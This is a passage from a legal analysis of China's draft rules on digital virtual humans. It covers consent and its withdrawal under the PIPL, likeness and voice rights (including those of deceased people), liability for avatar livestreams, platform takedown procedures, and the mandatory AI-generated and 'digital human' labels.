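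Huang thinks an ordinary software contract is too thin for this purpose and recommends a longer list of terms. Several of them concern rights in the avatar: whether the real person behind it, if there is one, has given valid permission that will last, whether every licence for the training material is in place, and who owns the figure, the voice and the generated content. Other terms divide up the work. For the cosmetics stream, the parties would need to decide in advance:

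- who checks the script, and who monitors the live replies
- who switches on the "digital human" label
- who handles complaints and has the power to stop the broadcast
- who keeps the logs and hands them over in an investigation
- who pays if the other side breaks the agreement

Huang also advises buyers to test the avatar's technical quality, such as its lip-sync accuracy and response time, before accepting it. Badly matched speech and movement can affect how far customers believe what the avatar tells them about a product, which matters legally as well as commercially.

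The brand's contract with the agency deserves the same care, even though the requirement CTILS describes covers only the provider's agreements. No contract can remove a duty that the draft places directly on a company. The contract could make the agency pay the brand's fine, but the brand could not excuse itself to the CAC by saying that reviewing content was the agency's job alone. Huang thinks a brand that streams on Douyin can rely to some extent on the platform's licences and account controls, as long as it follows the platform's rules on AI content.

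### Should the duties differ more by role?

The draft's defenders see its main strength as assigning responsibility along the whole chain. Li's report uses the phrase "full-chain governance" and cites the law professor Yu Xun, who says the draft allocates responsibility more clearly. In Chen's account, nobody may build a figure from a person's face or voice without consent, providers and users review what it does in operation, and platforms act as gatekeepers when it reaches the public. Chen expects this division to stop companies from blaming one another.

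The autumn advertising scandals support the case for regulating more than the provider. Cheap apps can produce sales videos in bulk, and the seller of a cream has a way of knowing whether it works, while the app's maker does not. The experts whom CCTV consulted want regulators to be able to trace who made the avatar, wrote the script, ran the account, bought the traffic, sold the product and kept the profit. Rules that bind only the provider would not cover most of those people.

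CTILS accepts that the classification is a useful start but objects that the three categories still have broadly similar duties, which could make enforcement and compliance harder. It suggests lighter duties for technical supporters that never deal with end users, and stricter duties for large commercial providers than for individuals working on personal creative projects.

The objection is weak as it applies to technical supporters. The draft assigns them few duties, and CTILS's own list of daily measures includes none for them. The filing duty applies only to services that can influence public opinion. Technical supporters' heavier obligations come from the 2022 provisions, which the draft would not replace.

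The objection is much stronger for providers and users, because Articles 13, 14 and 15 give both the same duties even though they can do very different things. The agency in the example can check a product claim and stop its own broadcast, but it cannot inspect or repair the vendor's model. The vendor can block whole categories of content for all its customers, but it cannot verify what each customer sells. If both must "review content" and the rules do not divide the task, each has a reason to assume that the other has done it, which is the blame-shifting that Chen expects the draft to prevent.

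Individuals are the hardest case because the definition of a service user includes them. Read literally, the draft would require a student who posts clips of a home-made virtual singer to have systems for monitoring risk and handling emergencies. Article 15 softens this by requiring staff and technology only in proportion to the scale of the operation, but the student would still have the same list of duties as a company.

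The final text could meet most of the objection while keeping responsibility spread along the chain. It could make the service user responsible for the truth of what a figure says about a product, and the provider responsible for how the model and tools behave. In the cosmetics example, the agency and the brand would answer for a claim in their own script, and the vendor would answer for a claim its software made up.

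## Consent to use a person's face, voice and data

To make a digital copy of a real person, a company films her face, records her voice and often captures her movements with cameras or sensors. Software turns the recordings into a model that can show her saying things she never said. Every step uses her personal data, so the PIPL already applies, as do her Civil Code rights.

### What the PIPL requires

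The PIPL gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, meaning data whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Article 28 lists biometrics, religious belief, specific identities, health, finances, location and all data about children under 14. In *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题*, the civil-law scholar Wang Liming (2022) argues that the statutory standard should usually decide whether data is sensitive, but that context should count too.

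Identifying features taken from a face or voice are biometric data. Whether movement data is sensitive depends more on context, because a recorded wave of the hand may identify nobody. Huang thinks a company is very likely processing sensitive data if it collects facial features, voice data, movement paths and speech habits to train a model or generate a virtual human. That seems right, because the company combines the data to reproduce one recognisable person. A recommended national standard with more detailed practices for sensitive data, GB/T 45574-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025).

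A company may process sensitive data only if it has a specific purpose, a real need and strict safeguards. Under Article 29 it also needs separate consent, which a person gives to that processing alone. A line about "promotional use" in an employment contract would not be enough. The company must tell the person why it needs the data and how the processing will affect them.

If the purpose, the method or the type of data changes, the company must ask for consent again. Suppose a performer agreed to an avatar that reads scripts, and the company later connects it to a language model that answers viewers. The company would be wise to get new consent, since the avatar can now say things nobody has checked. Yang Weiqin (2024) argues in *敏感个人信息告知同意规则的制度逻辑、规范解释与补强* that consent should help prevent and allocate risk as well as protect personal choice. Yang wants the consent requirements to adjust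 as the risk changes, so that processing stays within what the person expected.

For a child under 14, a parent or other guardian must consent, and the company must have special rules for handling the data. A 15-year-old singer can consent to data processing herself, although a related commercial contract will usually need a guardian's approval.

Anyone who has consented can withdraw consent under Article 15, and the company must make this easy. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Once someone withdraws, Article 47 requires the company to delete their data, even if they do not ask. The exceptions are data that a statute or State Council regulation requires the company to keep and data that is technically hard to delete. The company may only store and protect such data.

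Before it starts, the company must also carry out an impact assessment. Articles 55 and 56 require it to examine whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, what risks the person faces and whether the safeguards match those risks. It must keep the report for at least three years. If the company is cloning a presenter, it makes sense to decide during the assessment how it would remove her data if she left.

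In August 2026 the CAC published a separate draft, *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）* (2026), that would set tighter deadlines for companies that handle personal data on a large scale, generally that of at least 10 million people. These companies would have to show each person a structured list of what that person has agreed to. A company with a reason not to delete someone's data would have to reply within 15 working days, as 吴双 reported in *个人信息保护分层治理体系迎来制度完善* (2026). An expert quoted in that report expects the rules to cover Douyin and AI companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. Organisations that handle the data of fewer than 100,000 people can use simplified compliance measures, which may help a small avatar studio.

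### What the 2022 and 2023 AI rules add

Article 14 of the 2022 deep synthesis provisions requires providers and technical supporters to follow personal information law when their training data includes personal information. It also requires them to remind users of face- and voice-editing tools that they need separate consent from the person whose face or voice they edit.

Article 14 does not require the provider to check that the consent exists, so a pop-up reminder could be enough even if the user has taken the face from a stranger's video. The article's consent rule also mentions only editing, while Article 15 of the same provisions requires a security assessment for tools that "generate or edit" faces and voices. A company that trains a new avatar on someone's recordings could argue that it is generating a face, not editing one. That argument would not help it much, since the PIPL requires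 consent for the recordings anyway.

The 2023 generative AI measures cover both training data and the data users enter. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, and to have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information. Article 11 protects users' inputs and usage records. Providers may not collect personal information they do not need, and must promptly handle requests to see, correct or delete it. If an avatar answers shoppers' questions, Article 7 protects the performer whose recordings were used to train it, and Article 11 protects the shoppers.

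### What the draft would change

Article 7 of the draft would cover any organisation or individual that uses a person's sensitive data for modelling, image generation, scene building or similar activities. According to Huang, they would have to give the person full notice and lawfully obtain their separate consent. Digital Policy Alert adds that a parent or guardian would have to give separate consent for a child under 14.

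Most of this restates the PIPL for one industry. Chen sees the draft as turning the statute's general principles into concrete rules for virtual humans. The draft mainly makes the law clearer, because someone who builds an avatar could no longer argue that modelling is merely technical preparation or that the consent rule covers only editing. According to Mondaq's article, the consent requirement is likely to matter most for "lookalike" spokespeople and for training material scraped from the internet.

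Article 7 could also prevent companies from relying on a contract instead of consent. Article 13 of the PIPL allows processing without consent when it is necessary to perform a contract with the person. It is debatable whether that ground is enough for sensitive data. The CAC's August draft on large companies seems to assume that it can be, because its Article 11 requires separate consent for sensitive data where consent is the legal basis. Article 7 of the virtual human draft, as Huang paraphrases it, has no such limit. A company would therefore need a performer's separate consent even if it had a contract with her, unless the word "lawfully" is read to include the PIPL's exceptions.

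The draft's rules on withdrawing consent go further than the PIPL. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft requires personal information to be deleted after withdrawal and forbids keeping it "in any form". The summary includes no exception for data that the law requires a company to keep or that is technically hard to delete. The PIPL outranks the draft, so the PIPL's exceptions should still apply, but the final text would be clearer if it repeated them.

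The draft would also require the virtual human to be deregistered, which the PIPL does not mention. 段 and colleagues report this duty without qualification, whereas Digital Policy Alert gives an exception where the parties have "otherwise agreed". CTILS also uses the term "deregistration" for what a provider must do when it finds a significant risk. None of these sources explains what deregistration involves. Presumably the provider would have to close the virtual human's profile permanently, not just pause its broadcasts.

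Article 14 of the draft requires providers and service users to use lawfully sourced data for a specific purpose and keep it secure. This duty covers more than the performer's data. According to Huang, the data retailers would have to manage includes viewers' comments, voice inputs, customer profiles, product information and sales scripts, as well as the recordings used to build the avatar. Some of this is not personal data, so Article 14 is broader than the PIPL on this point.

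The draft also clarifies the brand's data duties. The PIPL places its main duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, so a brand that rents an avatar and sends its vendor a script could argue that the vendor makes those decisions. Under the draft, the brand would have data duties simply because it is a service user.

### A livestream host who withdraws

Suppose a livestream host gives valid separate consent for a vendor to clone her for a clothing brand. The vendor films her for two days, and her avatar then sells clothes every night for a year. At the end of the year, she writes to the vendor, the brand and her agency to withdraw her consent.

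The PIPL requires the avatar's broadcasts to stop, because each new stream uses her face and voice data. The vendor must also stop making new clips and stop using her recordings for training. The year of past broadcasts remains lawful, so she cannot claim they infringed her data rights just because she has since withdrawn her consent. If the draft were in force, the provider would also have to deregister the avatar unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

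The vendor must then delete the raw footage, the voice recordings, the scan of her face and the movement files. Copies matter as much as the originals, and the brand may have test clips, the agency audition footage, and a speech company voice samples. A supplier that processes data on another company's instructions must return or delete it when the arrangement ends, but somebody has to know where the copies are. The vendor should also delete any separate voice model that can only imitate the host.

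#### Old recordings

Replays of last year's streams are a harder case. The brand could argue that it made them lawfully and that withdrawing consent is not retroactive. The host could answer that each day a video stays on a public page is a new use of her data. Her argument is stronger for replays that still sell clothes, because the brand is still profiting from her face after she withdrew consent.

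Market regulation rules require livestream services to keep recordings of shopping streams for at least three years so that buyers and regulators can check what a seller promised. These are departmental rules, but the PIPL's exception for required storage mentions only statutes and State Council regulations, so a platform would probably rely on the separate PIPL ground for meeting legal obligations. The draft's ban on retention "in any form" would worsen this conflict, especially since the draft also requires providers and users to keep logs. The sensible solution is for platforms to take down the replays and restrict access to the archived copies until the retention period ends.

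#### Model parameters

Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. If the vendor used the host's recordings to improve a general model that serves thousands of customers, her data slightly changed many of those numbers, and the vendor cannot isolate and undo those changes. Retraining the model without her recordings could be very expensive.

The vendor could argue that the parameters no longer identify her and so are not personal information, but this is plausible only if nobody can make the model produce her face or voice. Otherwise, the vendor would have to rely on the PIPL's exception for data that is technically hard to delete. That exception allows only storage and protection, which does not fit a model that customers use every day. A filter that stops the model from reproducing her would reduce the harm, but neither the PIPL nor the summaries of the draft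 establishes that blocking an output counts as deletion. Huang advises companies to settle in advance what happens to model parameters when a contract ends.

#### Material that the brand partly owns

By the end of the year, the avatar also has a stage name, a wardrobe, a catchphrase and a backstory, all of which the brand may have paid for. The brand can keep whatever does not identify the host. For example, it could give a new, invented character the clothes and backstory, provided viewers would not still recognise the host.

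Owning the copyright in a video or 3D model does not give a brand permission to process the personal data in it. If a host and the brand jointly own the finished character and she withdraws her consent, she keeps her share, but the brand could be left with a character it cannot show. Group scenes are the most awkward case, because the brand may have to cut her out of an advert with four other presenters who still want to appear.

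### When an agency signs for the performer

The host in the example consented herself, but many Chinese livestream hosts work through agencies known as MCNs, which sign brand deals for them. Huang says this arrangement needs particular care because the draft requires the separate consent of the natural person.

An agency may have broad authority to negotiate for a host, but a general clause in her management contract would be a weak basis for cloning her. She might have signed it before the brand, the vendor or the technology existed, so she could not have been told how this avatar would use her data. The contract ground in the PIPL is little help either, because she must be a party to the contract, and the agency's deal with the vendor may not include her.

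Article 23 of the PIPL also requires separate consent when a company gives personal data to another company that will decide for itself how to use it. The company providing the data must tell the person who the recipient is and what it will do with the data. An agency can therefore break the law by sending its library of footage to a vendor, even before anyone builds an avatar.

Huang recommends attaching the performer's own authorisation letter to the main contract with the supplier. A careful brand would have the host sign the letter personally after reading a description of the avatar, and would give her a direct contact for withdrawing consent so she need not go through the agency. The same care makes sense when an employer wants to copy its shop staff, because consent must be voluntary and an employee may worry that refusing could affect her job.

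### Whether a contract can limit withdrawal

Huang regards the tension between a stable licence and free withdrawal of consent as the most important practical issue in this area. A brand may spend heavily on an avatar and plan several seasons around it. If the performer can end the project with one message, the investment is risky, and she may be able to threaten withdrawal to get a higher fee. But a person who signs at 20 could find her face being used at 35 to sell products she has come to dislike.

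Huang recommends using the contract to define the consequences of withdrawal as far as the law allows. The contract should set how long the permission lasts, how the companies will delete the data and take the avatar offline, and what they will do with earlier material. It should also list the brands, products, regions and channels the permission covers, and state whether anyone may retrain the model.

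None of these terms removes the right to withdraw consent, and probably no term could. Article 15 of the PIPL gives that right to anyone whose data is processed on the basis of their consent, with no exception for people who promise not to use it. A clause that made consent irrevocable for ten years would defeat the article's purpose.

The draft's phrase "unless otherwise agreed" makes more sense if it lets the parties keep the character with a new face and voice, or lets the host return on new terms. Read broadly, it would also let them agree to keep the avatar unchanged after the host withdraws consent, and this is the best argument that an avatar can survive withdrawal. But Digital Policy Alert attaches the phrase to the cancellation of the virtual human, not to the deletion of personal data, and an avatar cannot keep a host's face once the vendor has deleted the data behind it. A departmental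 rule also could not take away a statutory right.

The parties have more freedom to agree on the financial consequences of withdrawing consent. The PIPL does not address whether a performer who withdraws early must repay part of her fee. A term requiring her to return payment for the unused months seems defensible, since it covers work the brand will not receive. A penalty of several times her annual income would effectively prevent her from withdrawing, and a court can reduce agreed damages that far exceed the actual loss. The Civil Code's rules on ending a likeness licence would also affect what she owes.

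A brand that needs a presenter for ten years can avoid most of this risk by creating a fictional one. If it wants a real person's face, it can license the face one season at a time and keep that person's data in a separate model that the vendor can delete.

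## Rights in likeness, voice and name, including those of the dead

A performer's consent to data processing allows a company to record her and build a model from the recordings. The company needs further permission to put her face in an advertisement, use her stage name or give her voice to another character. Those uses fall under the personality rights in the Civil Code, which the draft's second chapter relies on.

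### What the Civil Code protects

Article 1018 of the Civil Code defines a likeness as a particular person's external image, shown in a medium such as film, sculpture or painting, by which others can recognise that person. The definition covers more than faces, so a silhouette could be enough. Under Article 1019, nobody may make, use or publish another person's likeness without consent unless a law provides otherwise. It also bans defacing a likeness or forging one with information technology, which covers deepfakes. Earlier law mainly targeted use for profit, but the Civil Code dropped that condition, so a non-commercial video can infringe too.

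Article 1023 protects voice by reference to the rules on likeness, not through detailed rules specific to voice. A voice is therefore protected only if the speaker is recognisable, and using it normally requires the speaker's consent.

Pen names, stage names and online names get the same protection as legal names if they are reasonably well known and someone else's use of them is likely to confuse the public. 何, 宋 and colleagues explain this rule in *虚拟数字人系列之二*, the second part of Han Kun's series on virtual humans, and add that a virtual human has no personality rights because it is not a legal person. If a rival copies a virtual idol, the idol's owner has to rely on copyright, trademark or unfair competition law.

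The Civil Code protects reputation separately from likeness, by banning insult and defamation. Lies told through an avatar can defame a real person even if the avatar's face is invented, and a flattering copy of someone's face can infringe their likeness without harming their reputation.

A person's own rights end at death, but Article 994 of the Civil Code lets the spouse, children and parents sue anyone who harms the dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives, such as siblings and grandchildren, can sue only if no spouse, child or parent is alive. The article does not mention voice, but its list is open-ended, so a court could include voice.

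### Infringing a likeness without misusing data

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) regulates what a company does with someone's data, even if no audience sees the result, whereas personality rights in likeness and voice depend on whether people recognise the person.

A company can violate either the PIPL or a person's likeness rights without violating both. If a company scans a dancer's face without her consent to improve a general model, and the model never produces anyone who looks like her, the company has broken the PIPL but has not published her likeness. If an artist sculpts a 3D figure of a famous actor from memory and uses it to sell shoes, there may be no biometric data that requires consent, but the actor still has a likeness claim.

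Valid consent to data processing is also no defence to a degrading portrayal. For example, a comedian's consent to an avatar of her reading product descriptions does not cover using it to mock her.

### The draft's rights chapter

The draft would forbid companies to create, without consent, a digital virtual human that people can identify as a specific real person. The state-run international broadcaster CGTN (2026) says the person can be identified by a name, an image, a voice or closely imitated features. 中国之声 lists the protected rights as likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information.

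段 and colleagues identify several rules in the draft that the companion-AI measures lack: detailed licensing rules for likeness and voice, rules on using the personality interests of the dead, and protection for well-known pen, stage and online names. The draft also bans infringing someone's personality rights by defacing or degrading them.

The draft would ban making or using a virtual human in ways that infringe rights in other people's writing, art, photographs, music or films, according to Digital Policy Alert. Because the ban applies only to infringement, companies would still have to check copyright and other laws to see what they may do.

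Accounts of the rule on the dead give little detail. 段 and colleagues mention the rule without describing it. gentic.news, a technology news site, reports that companies could not use a dead person's data without the family's consent. That reading is plausible but needs checking against the final text.

| Draft rule | Existing law | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| No recognisable replica without consent | Civil Code, Articles 1019 and 1023 | Mostly a restatement; mentions imitated features |
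| No defacing or degrading portrayals | Article 1019 on likeness, Article 1024 on reputation | May extend the ban on defacing to other personality rights |
| Protection of well-known assumed names | Article 1017, if the public could be confused | A restatement, unless the final text drops the confusion test |
| Rules on digital versions of the dead | Article 994 lets relatives sue over harm | Probably requires the family's permission in advance |
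| Respect for intellectual property | Copyright, trademark and related laws | A restatement for providers and users |

The larger change is in who can enforce these rights. Under the Civil Code, the person harmed normally has to find the infringer, collect evidence and sue. The draft would let the CAC issue a warning, order a correction, suspend a service or impose a fine, even if nobody has sued. Chen argues that private claims may not be enough because copying someone is cheap, the copies spread quickly, and evidence is hard to collect. That argument is strongest for ordinary people, who may be unable to afford a lawsuit over one video.

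Part of this power already exists. Article 4 of the 2023 generative AI measures forbids infringing the same five rights that 中国之声 lists, and Article 6 of the 2022 deep synthesis provisions bans using synthesis to violate others' lawful rights. The draft would extend public enforcement to figures made without AI and to the businesses that use them. Fines go to the state, and a victim who wants compensation or an apology would still need a settlement or a judgment.

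### The 2024 voice ruling and the 2026 guidelines

Chinese courts were ruling on these rights before the draft appeared. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided an AI voice case involving a voice actor who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software company, which used them to make a text-to-speech product. The actor then discovered that her voice was on sale in a dubbing app.

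The court held that her rights extended to the AI voice because listeners could link it to her by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The media company's copyright did not entitle it to let others clone her voice. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). Businesses that had resold or used the product without fault did not have to pay damages.

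The Supreme People's Court's guidelines of 7 September 2026 apply the same basic approach to faces and voices throughout the country. Under the guidelines, according to Xinhua, an AI service can be liable if it does not act in time after being notified that its system has produced infringing content. A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce such content can also be liable.

Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, emphasised in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) that liability under the guidelines depends on fault. In Shen's view, this protects innovation by preventing courts from imposing liability indiscriminately. Fault matters mainly for damages, because the Civil Code lets a victim demand that an infringement stop without proving fault. A shop that innocently bought a cloned voice may therefore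 owe no damages but still have to stop using it.

The guidelines also explain how courts should use personality-rights injunctions, which the Civil Code introduced. These order a stop to an infringement that is under way or about to happen, without making the victim wait for a full trial. Shen notes that the order must go no further than necessary, which could mean blocking one avatar while the rest of the service continues.

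### A lookalike spokesperson

Suppose a phone brand cannot afford a film star, so it hires a dancer who resembles her. With the dancer's consent, the brand scans her and builds an avatar from the scan. The brand has processed only the dancer's data, so the star has no obvious claim under the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL).

If a brand makes an avatar by scanning a dancer who looks like a star, the star's Civil Code claim depends on whether viewers recognise her in the avatar. The dancer has rights in her own face, and the law cannot sensibly stop her from working because she looks like someone famous. An accurate avatar of the dancer, shown under her own name, would probably be lawful. The legal risk grows if the brand narrows the avatar's nose to match the star's, adds the star's best-known hairstyle and catchphrase, or captions the video "guess who", because it is then selling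 the star's identity.

The draft's reference to closely imitated features would make this kind of case easier to bring. CGTN says the rules would probably forbid the Tom Cruise deepfakes that spread on TikTok in 2021, which were made with the impersonator Miles Fisher. Huang advises brands to obtain likeness, voice and name licences whenever an avatar is based on, or highly similar to, a particular person.

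Blended faces are harder to judge, because an AI actor may have one star's eyes and another's jaw. *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (孙天骄, 2026), a Legal Daily report on AI characters, describes viewers commenting under popular AI dramas that the male lead seems to have a particular star's face. Such comments would be useful evidence that viewers recognise the star, though a few fans seeing a resemblance would not be enough.

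Unfair competition law offers another route when a brand clearly exploits someone's fame. *人格标识商品化权研究*, a study of the commercial use of names, faces and voices, considers whether China needs a separate right to control such use, like the one developed in the United States. It suggests protecting these commercial interests under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law instead. That approach would suit celebrities who have lost advertising income better than those whose main harm is humiliation.

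### A dead singer recreated by fans

Fans of a dead singer collect concert footage, train a model on it and post videos in which she performs new songs. They charge nothing and label every video as AI-generated. Her parents find the videos painful and want them removed.

The parents can sue under Article 994. The fans could cite Article 1020, which allows limited use of an already public likeness for personal study or art appreciation, but this exception fits a fan experimenting at home much better than one who posts videos to thousands of strangers. The AI label doesn't replace permission. The fans' best argument is that a respectful, free tribute does not harm the interests Article 994 protects, though this is less convincing if the avatar gives interviews or expresses opinions the singer never held.

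If the draft requires family consent, as gentic.news reports, the fans would need it before they started. If the singer left no close relatives, a private claim would be unlikely, but the CAC could still enforce the rule against the service. It is less clear who could then give consent.

A singer's widow might license a hologram tour that the singer's parents oppose, and Article 994 does not rank spouse, parents and children. The final rules should specify whether one relative's consent is enough and whether the singer's own recorded wishes take priority.

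Family consent would not give the fans rights in the music. They may need permission from the songwriter and the record company to use the songs and recordings. Her heirs may also control rights in her performances.

Making avatars of the dead is a growing business as well as a fan hobby. Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* presents the draft partly as a response to controversial replicas of dead people. Bereaved families often commission the avatars, in which case the people who consent are also the customers. In *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, the philosopher Huang Jinquan recognises the wish to preserve memories and emotional bonds, but warns of dependence and violations of human dignity. Requiring family consent does little to prevent either when the family wants the avatar. Recorded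 wishes would help more, because people could refuse while they are alive.

### A cloned voice with no face

The draft probably would not apply to a navigation app that gives directions in the cloned voice of a famous dubbing actor, because the app shows only a map on screen.

The actor still has a strong claim. Article 1023 protects a voice even when no face is shown, the 2024 ruling concerned this kind of product, and the 2026 guidelines cover cloned voices. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions also apply to voice generation and editing. If the company gave the same voice to an invented cartoon driver with a human face, the draft would apply too, and the voice alone could make the figure a replica of the actor.

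In March 2026, according to 孙天骄, more than 20 voice actors at a well-known dubbing company jointly condemned AI "voice theft", and other well-known actors followed. Their statements forbid anyone to collect their voices for AI training or synthesis without permission, or to generate highly similar audio. A statement cannot create a right to stop every similar voice, because some people naturally sound alike. But a company that cloned one of these actors' voices after this public refusal would struggle to claim good faith.

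### What a performer's licence should specify

An existing endorsement contract does not automatically allow a brand to make, train, copy or run a digital double of the performer, as Huang warns. The brand needs a licence for the avatar itself. Besides its duration, regions, channels and brands, and the terms on retraining and old material, Huang recommends that the licence specify:

- the rights it covers, including likeness, voice, legal name, stage name or nickname, and the performer's stage image
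- the commercial settings in which the avatar may appear
- whether anyone may develop the avatar further or generate new content with it
- who owns the figure, the voice recordings and the generated content, and how each may be used

Vague wording in a likeness licence is riskier for the brand than for the performer because, under Article 1021 of the Civil Code, courts interpret disputed terms in favour of the person depicted. A licence for "all promotional materials" signed before the brand used AI might therefore not cover an avatar that improvises.

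The Civil Code also has rules on ending a likeness licence, which are separate from the right to withdraw consent to data processing. If the licence has no clear term, either side may end it on reasonable notice. If it has a fixed term, Article 1022 lets the performer end it early if she has a legitimate reason and gives reasonable notice. She must compensate the brand for its losses unless the reason was outside her responsibility. A performer who leaves because the brand used her avatar in a fraud is therefore in a much better position than one who leaves for a higher offer.

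### Notice and takedown

When an unauthorised avatar appears on a video platform, the victim often wants it removed more urgently than she wants damages. Articles 1195 and 1196 of the Civil Code set out a procedure:

1. The victim sends the platform a notice with her real identity and preliminary evidence of infringement.
2. The platform promptly forwards the notice to the person who posted the video. It also takes measures that fit the evidence and the type of service, such as deleting or blocking the video.
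3. The poster can reply with a statement that there is no infringement, again with identity and preliminary evidence.
4. The platform forwards the reply to the victim and tells her that she can complain to the authorities or sue.
5. If the platform does not hear within a reasonable time that she has done so, it must lift the measures.

A platform that ignores a valid notice shares liability for the additional harm. Under Article 1197, it is also jointly liable, even without a notice, if it knew or should have known about an infringement and did nothing. Someone who sends a mistaken notice can be liable for the damage it causes. The notice procedure lets a platform respond to a dispute without having to decide who is right.

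CTILS objects that the draft's duties to process complaints and to suspend a service over a "significant risk" could upset this balance and indirectly increase platforms' liability. It points out that the Civil Code does not require a platform to remove material merely because a user has reported it.

The conflict alleged in the objection is not fundamental, because notice and takedown mainly determines when a platform is liable to a victim and does not prevent a regulator from imposing other duties. The 2022 provisions already require deep synthesis providers to run complaint channels and act on illegal content they discover. The draft's new duties also fall on providers of virtual human services. A site like Douyin that only carries other people's videos would still follow the Civil Code procedure, with the label as its main new duty.

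Many avatar vendors do more than host content. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court published a model case about an "AI companion" app whose users had created companions with a celebrity's name and picture. The court that heard the case held the company responsible because the app's design had encouraged users to create these companions, so the company was not a neutral host. A vendor that makes an avatar's face to a customer's order has an even weaker claim to be a neutral host.

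CTILS make a stronger case about indirect liability. A provider that has to monitor its service and keep logs will find it harder to deny that it should have known about an infringement, so a duty owed to the CAC could help a victim win damages under Article 1197. That may be fair when a provider has ignored an obvious deepfake of a celebrity, but it is less fair when the dispute depends on a licence that the provider has never seen.

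Unfounded complaints are the other danger. A competitor could report a brand's avatar as an unauthorised copy just before Singles' Day, China's largest shopping festival. Under the Civil Code, the competitor must supply evidence, and the brand can reply and have the avatar restored. CTILS's account of the draft doesn't mention a right to reply or a way to restore the avatar, and a provider might deregister it to avoid a fine.

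The CAC could fix most of this by defining "significant risk". Ongoing fraud and sexual deepfakes justify immediate suspension, but a disagreement over whether a contract covers a second season does not. For contested claims, the final text could direct providers to the Civil Code procedure and allow deregistration only after the avatar's owner has had a chance to reply.

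## The continuous "digital human" label

Viewers may mistake a performer's avatar for the performer herself, even when the brand using it holds every licence it needs. Chinese AI rules have used labels to address this risk since the 2022 deep synthesis provisions. Article 13 of the draft would add a label specifically for virtual humans, which would have to stay on screen as long as the figure does.

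### From a general mark to a detailed standard

The 2022 provisions set two levels of labelling. Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their services generate or edit, in a way that doesn't interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a prominent label where content could confuse or mislead the public. It lists the services that carry this risk, including imitations of human conversation, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic immersive scenes. For other services, providers only have to offer a labelling tool and tell users about it.

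An AI shopping host falls under Article 17 of the 2022 provisions because its face and voice are synthetic. But the article requires only a prominent label in a "reasonable" position and doesn't specify wording, size or duration, so two providers could comply with very different labels. The 2023 generative AI measures added no detail, since their Article 12 only requires providers to label generated images, video and similar content in line with the 2022 provisions.

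The 2025 labelling measures and their mandatory standard added the detail. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes the two texts as implementing existing duties under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. An expert commentary on the news site 环球网, *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (2025), calls them a more detailed and technical version of the 2022 principle.

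The 2025 measures also rank lower than the texts they build on. In a Q&A on the measures, the CAC calls them a "normative document", a type of official text that ranks below a departmental rule. They set no fines, and Article 13 leaves violations to existing laws and rules.

### Labels for people and labels for machines

Under Article 4 of the 2025 measures, a video that could mislead the public needs an explicit label in its opening picture and another near the player. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional. If a provider lets users download or export the content, the file must contain the explicit label too.

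The standard, GB 45438-2025, turns this into measurements. The text in a video must:

- contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with the word for "generated" or "synthesised"
- sit at an edge or corner of the opening picture
- be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side
- stay visible for at least two seconds at normal speed

On a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the characters must therefore be at least 54 pixels high. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". On screens where people interact with an AI system, the standard requires text that stays visible, near the content or elsewhere on the screen.

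Implicit labels go into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture or video. The standard requires a field marked "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It records whether the content is AI-generated, who produced it and the producer's unique number for it. It also records the platform that distributes the content and that platform's own number for it. Each file may carry only one such label. A spare field can hold a digital signature that helps show whether someone has altered the record.

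Digital watermarks, which hide the information in the image or sound itself, are optional. The CAC explains in its note that watermarking multimedia files is still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Metadata labels are cheaper, but they are lost when someone films a screen with a phone, because this creates a new file. Beijing's draft local standard is stricter and calls for hidden labels that can still be read after compression, cropping and interference. It also recommends marking virtual hosts "数字人", the Chinese for "digital human".

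### How platforms sort what people upload

Article 6 of the 2025 measures requires platforms to check for labels and tell viewers how strong the evidence is that content is AI-generated. The standard gives each result a number in the metadata.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Metadata value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
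| No such metadata, but the uploader declares the content AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In each case the platform must put a prominent notice near the content and add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. It must also provide a labelling tool and remind uploaders to declare AI content, which Article 10 requires them to do.

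Oddly, under this ranking, an uploader who declares that a video is AI-generated gets a weaker notice than one whose file carries the right metadata, even if the second uploader never mentions AI. The CAC may have chosen this order because a platform can read metadata automatically but cannot easily check a declaration, and because some people might falsely declare a genuine recording to be AI-generated to discredit it. The CAC's note does not explain the choice.

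The system also has no category for content that is certainly not AI-generated. An unlabelled video may be genuine, or its maker may have removed the metadata and left no sign the platform could detect. This is a reason to put a label in the picture, where viewers can see it, rather than rely on the platform alone.

### What Article 13 would add

According to Huang, Article 13 of the draft would require a prominent notice containing the words "数字人" to appear continuously in the area where the figure is displayed, from the moment the service begins. Providers, users and platforms would share this duty and would also have to follow the national rules on labelling AI content.

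The "digital human" label describes the figure, while the "AI-generated" label describes how the content was made. A notice reading only "数字人" ("digital human") would not satisfy the 2025 standard, because it mentions neither AI nor generation. A single notice reading "AI生成数字人" ("AI-generated digital human") should satisfy both requirements if it also meets the rules on size, position and time.

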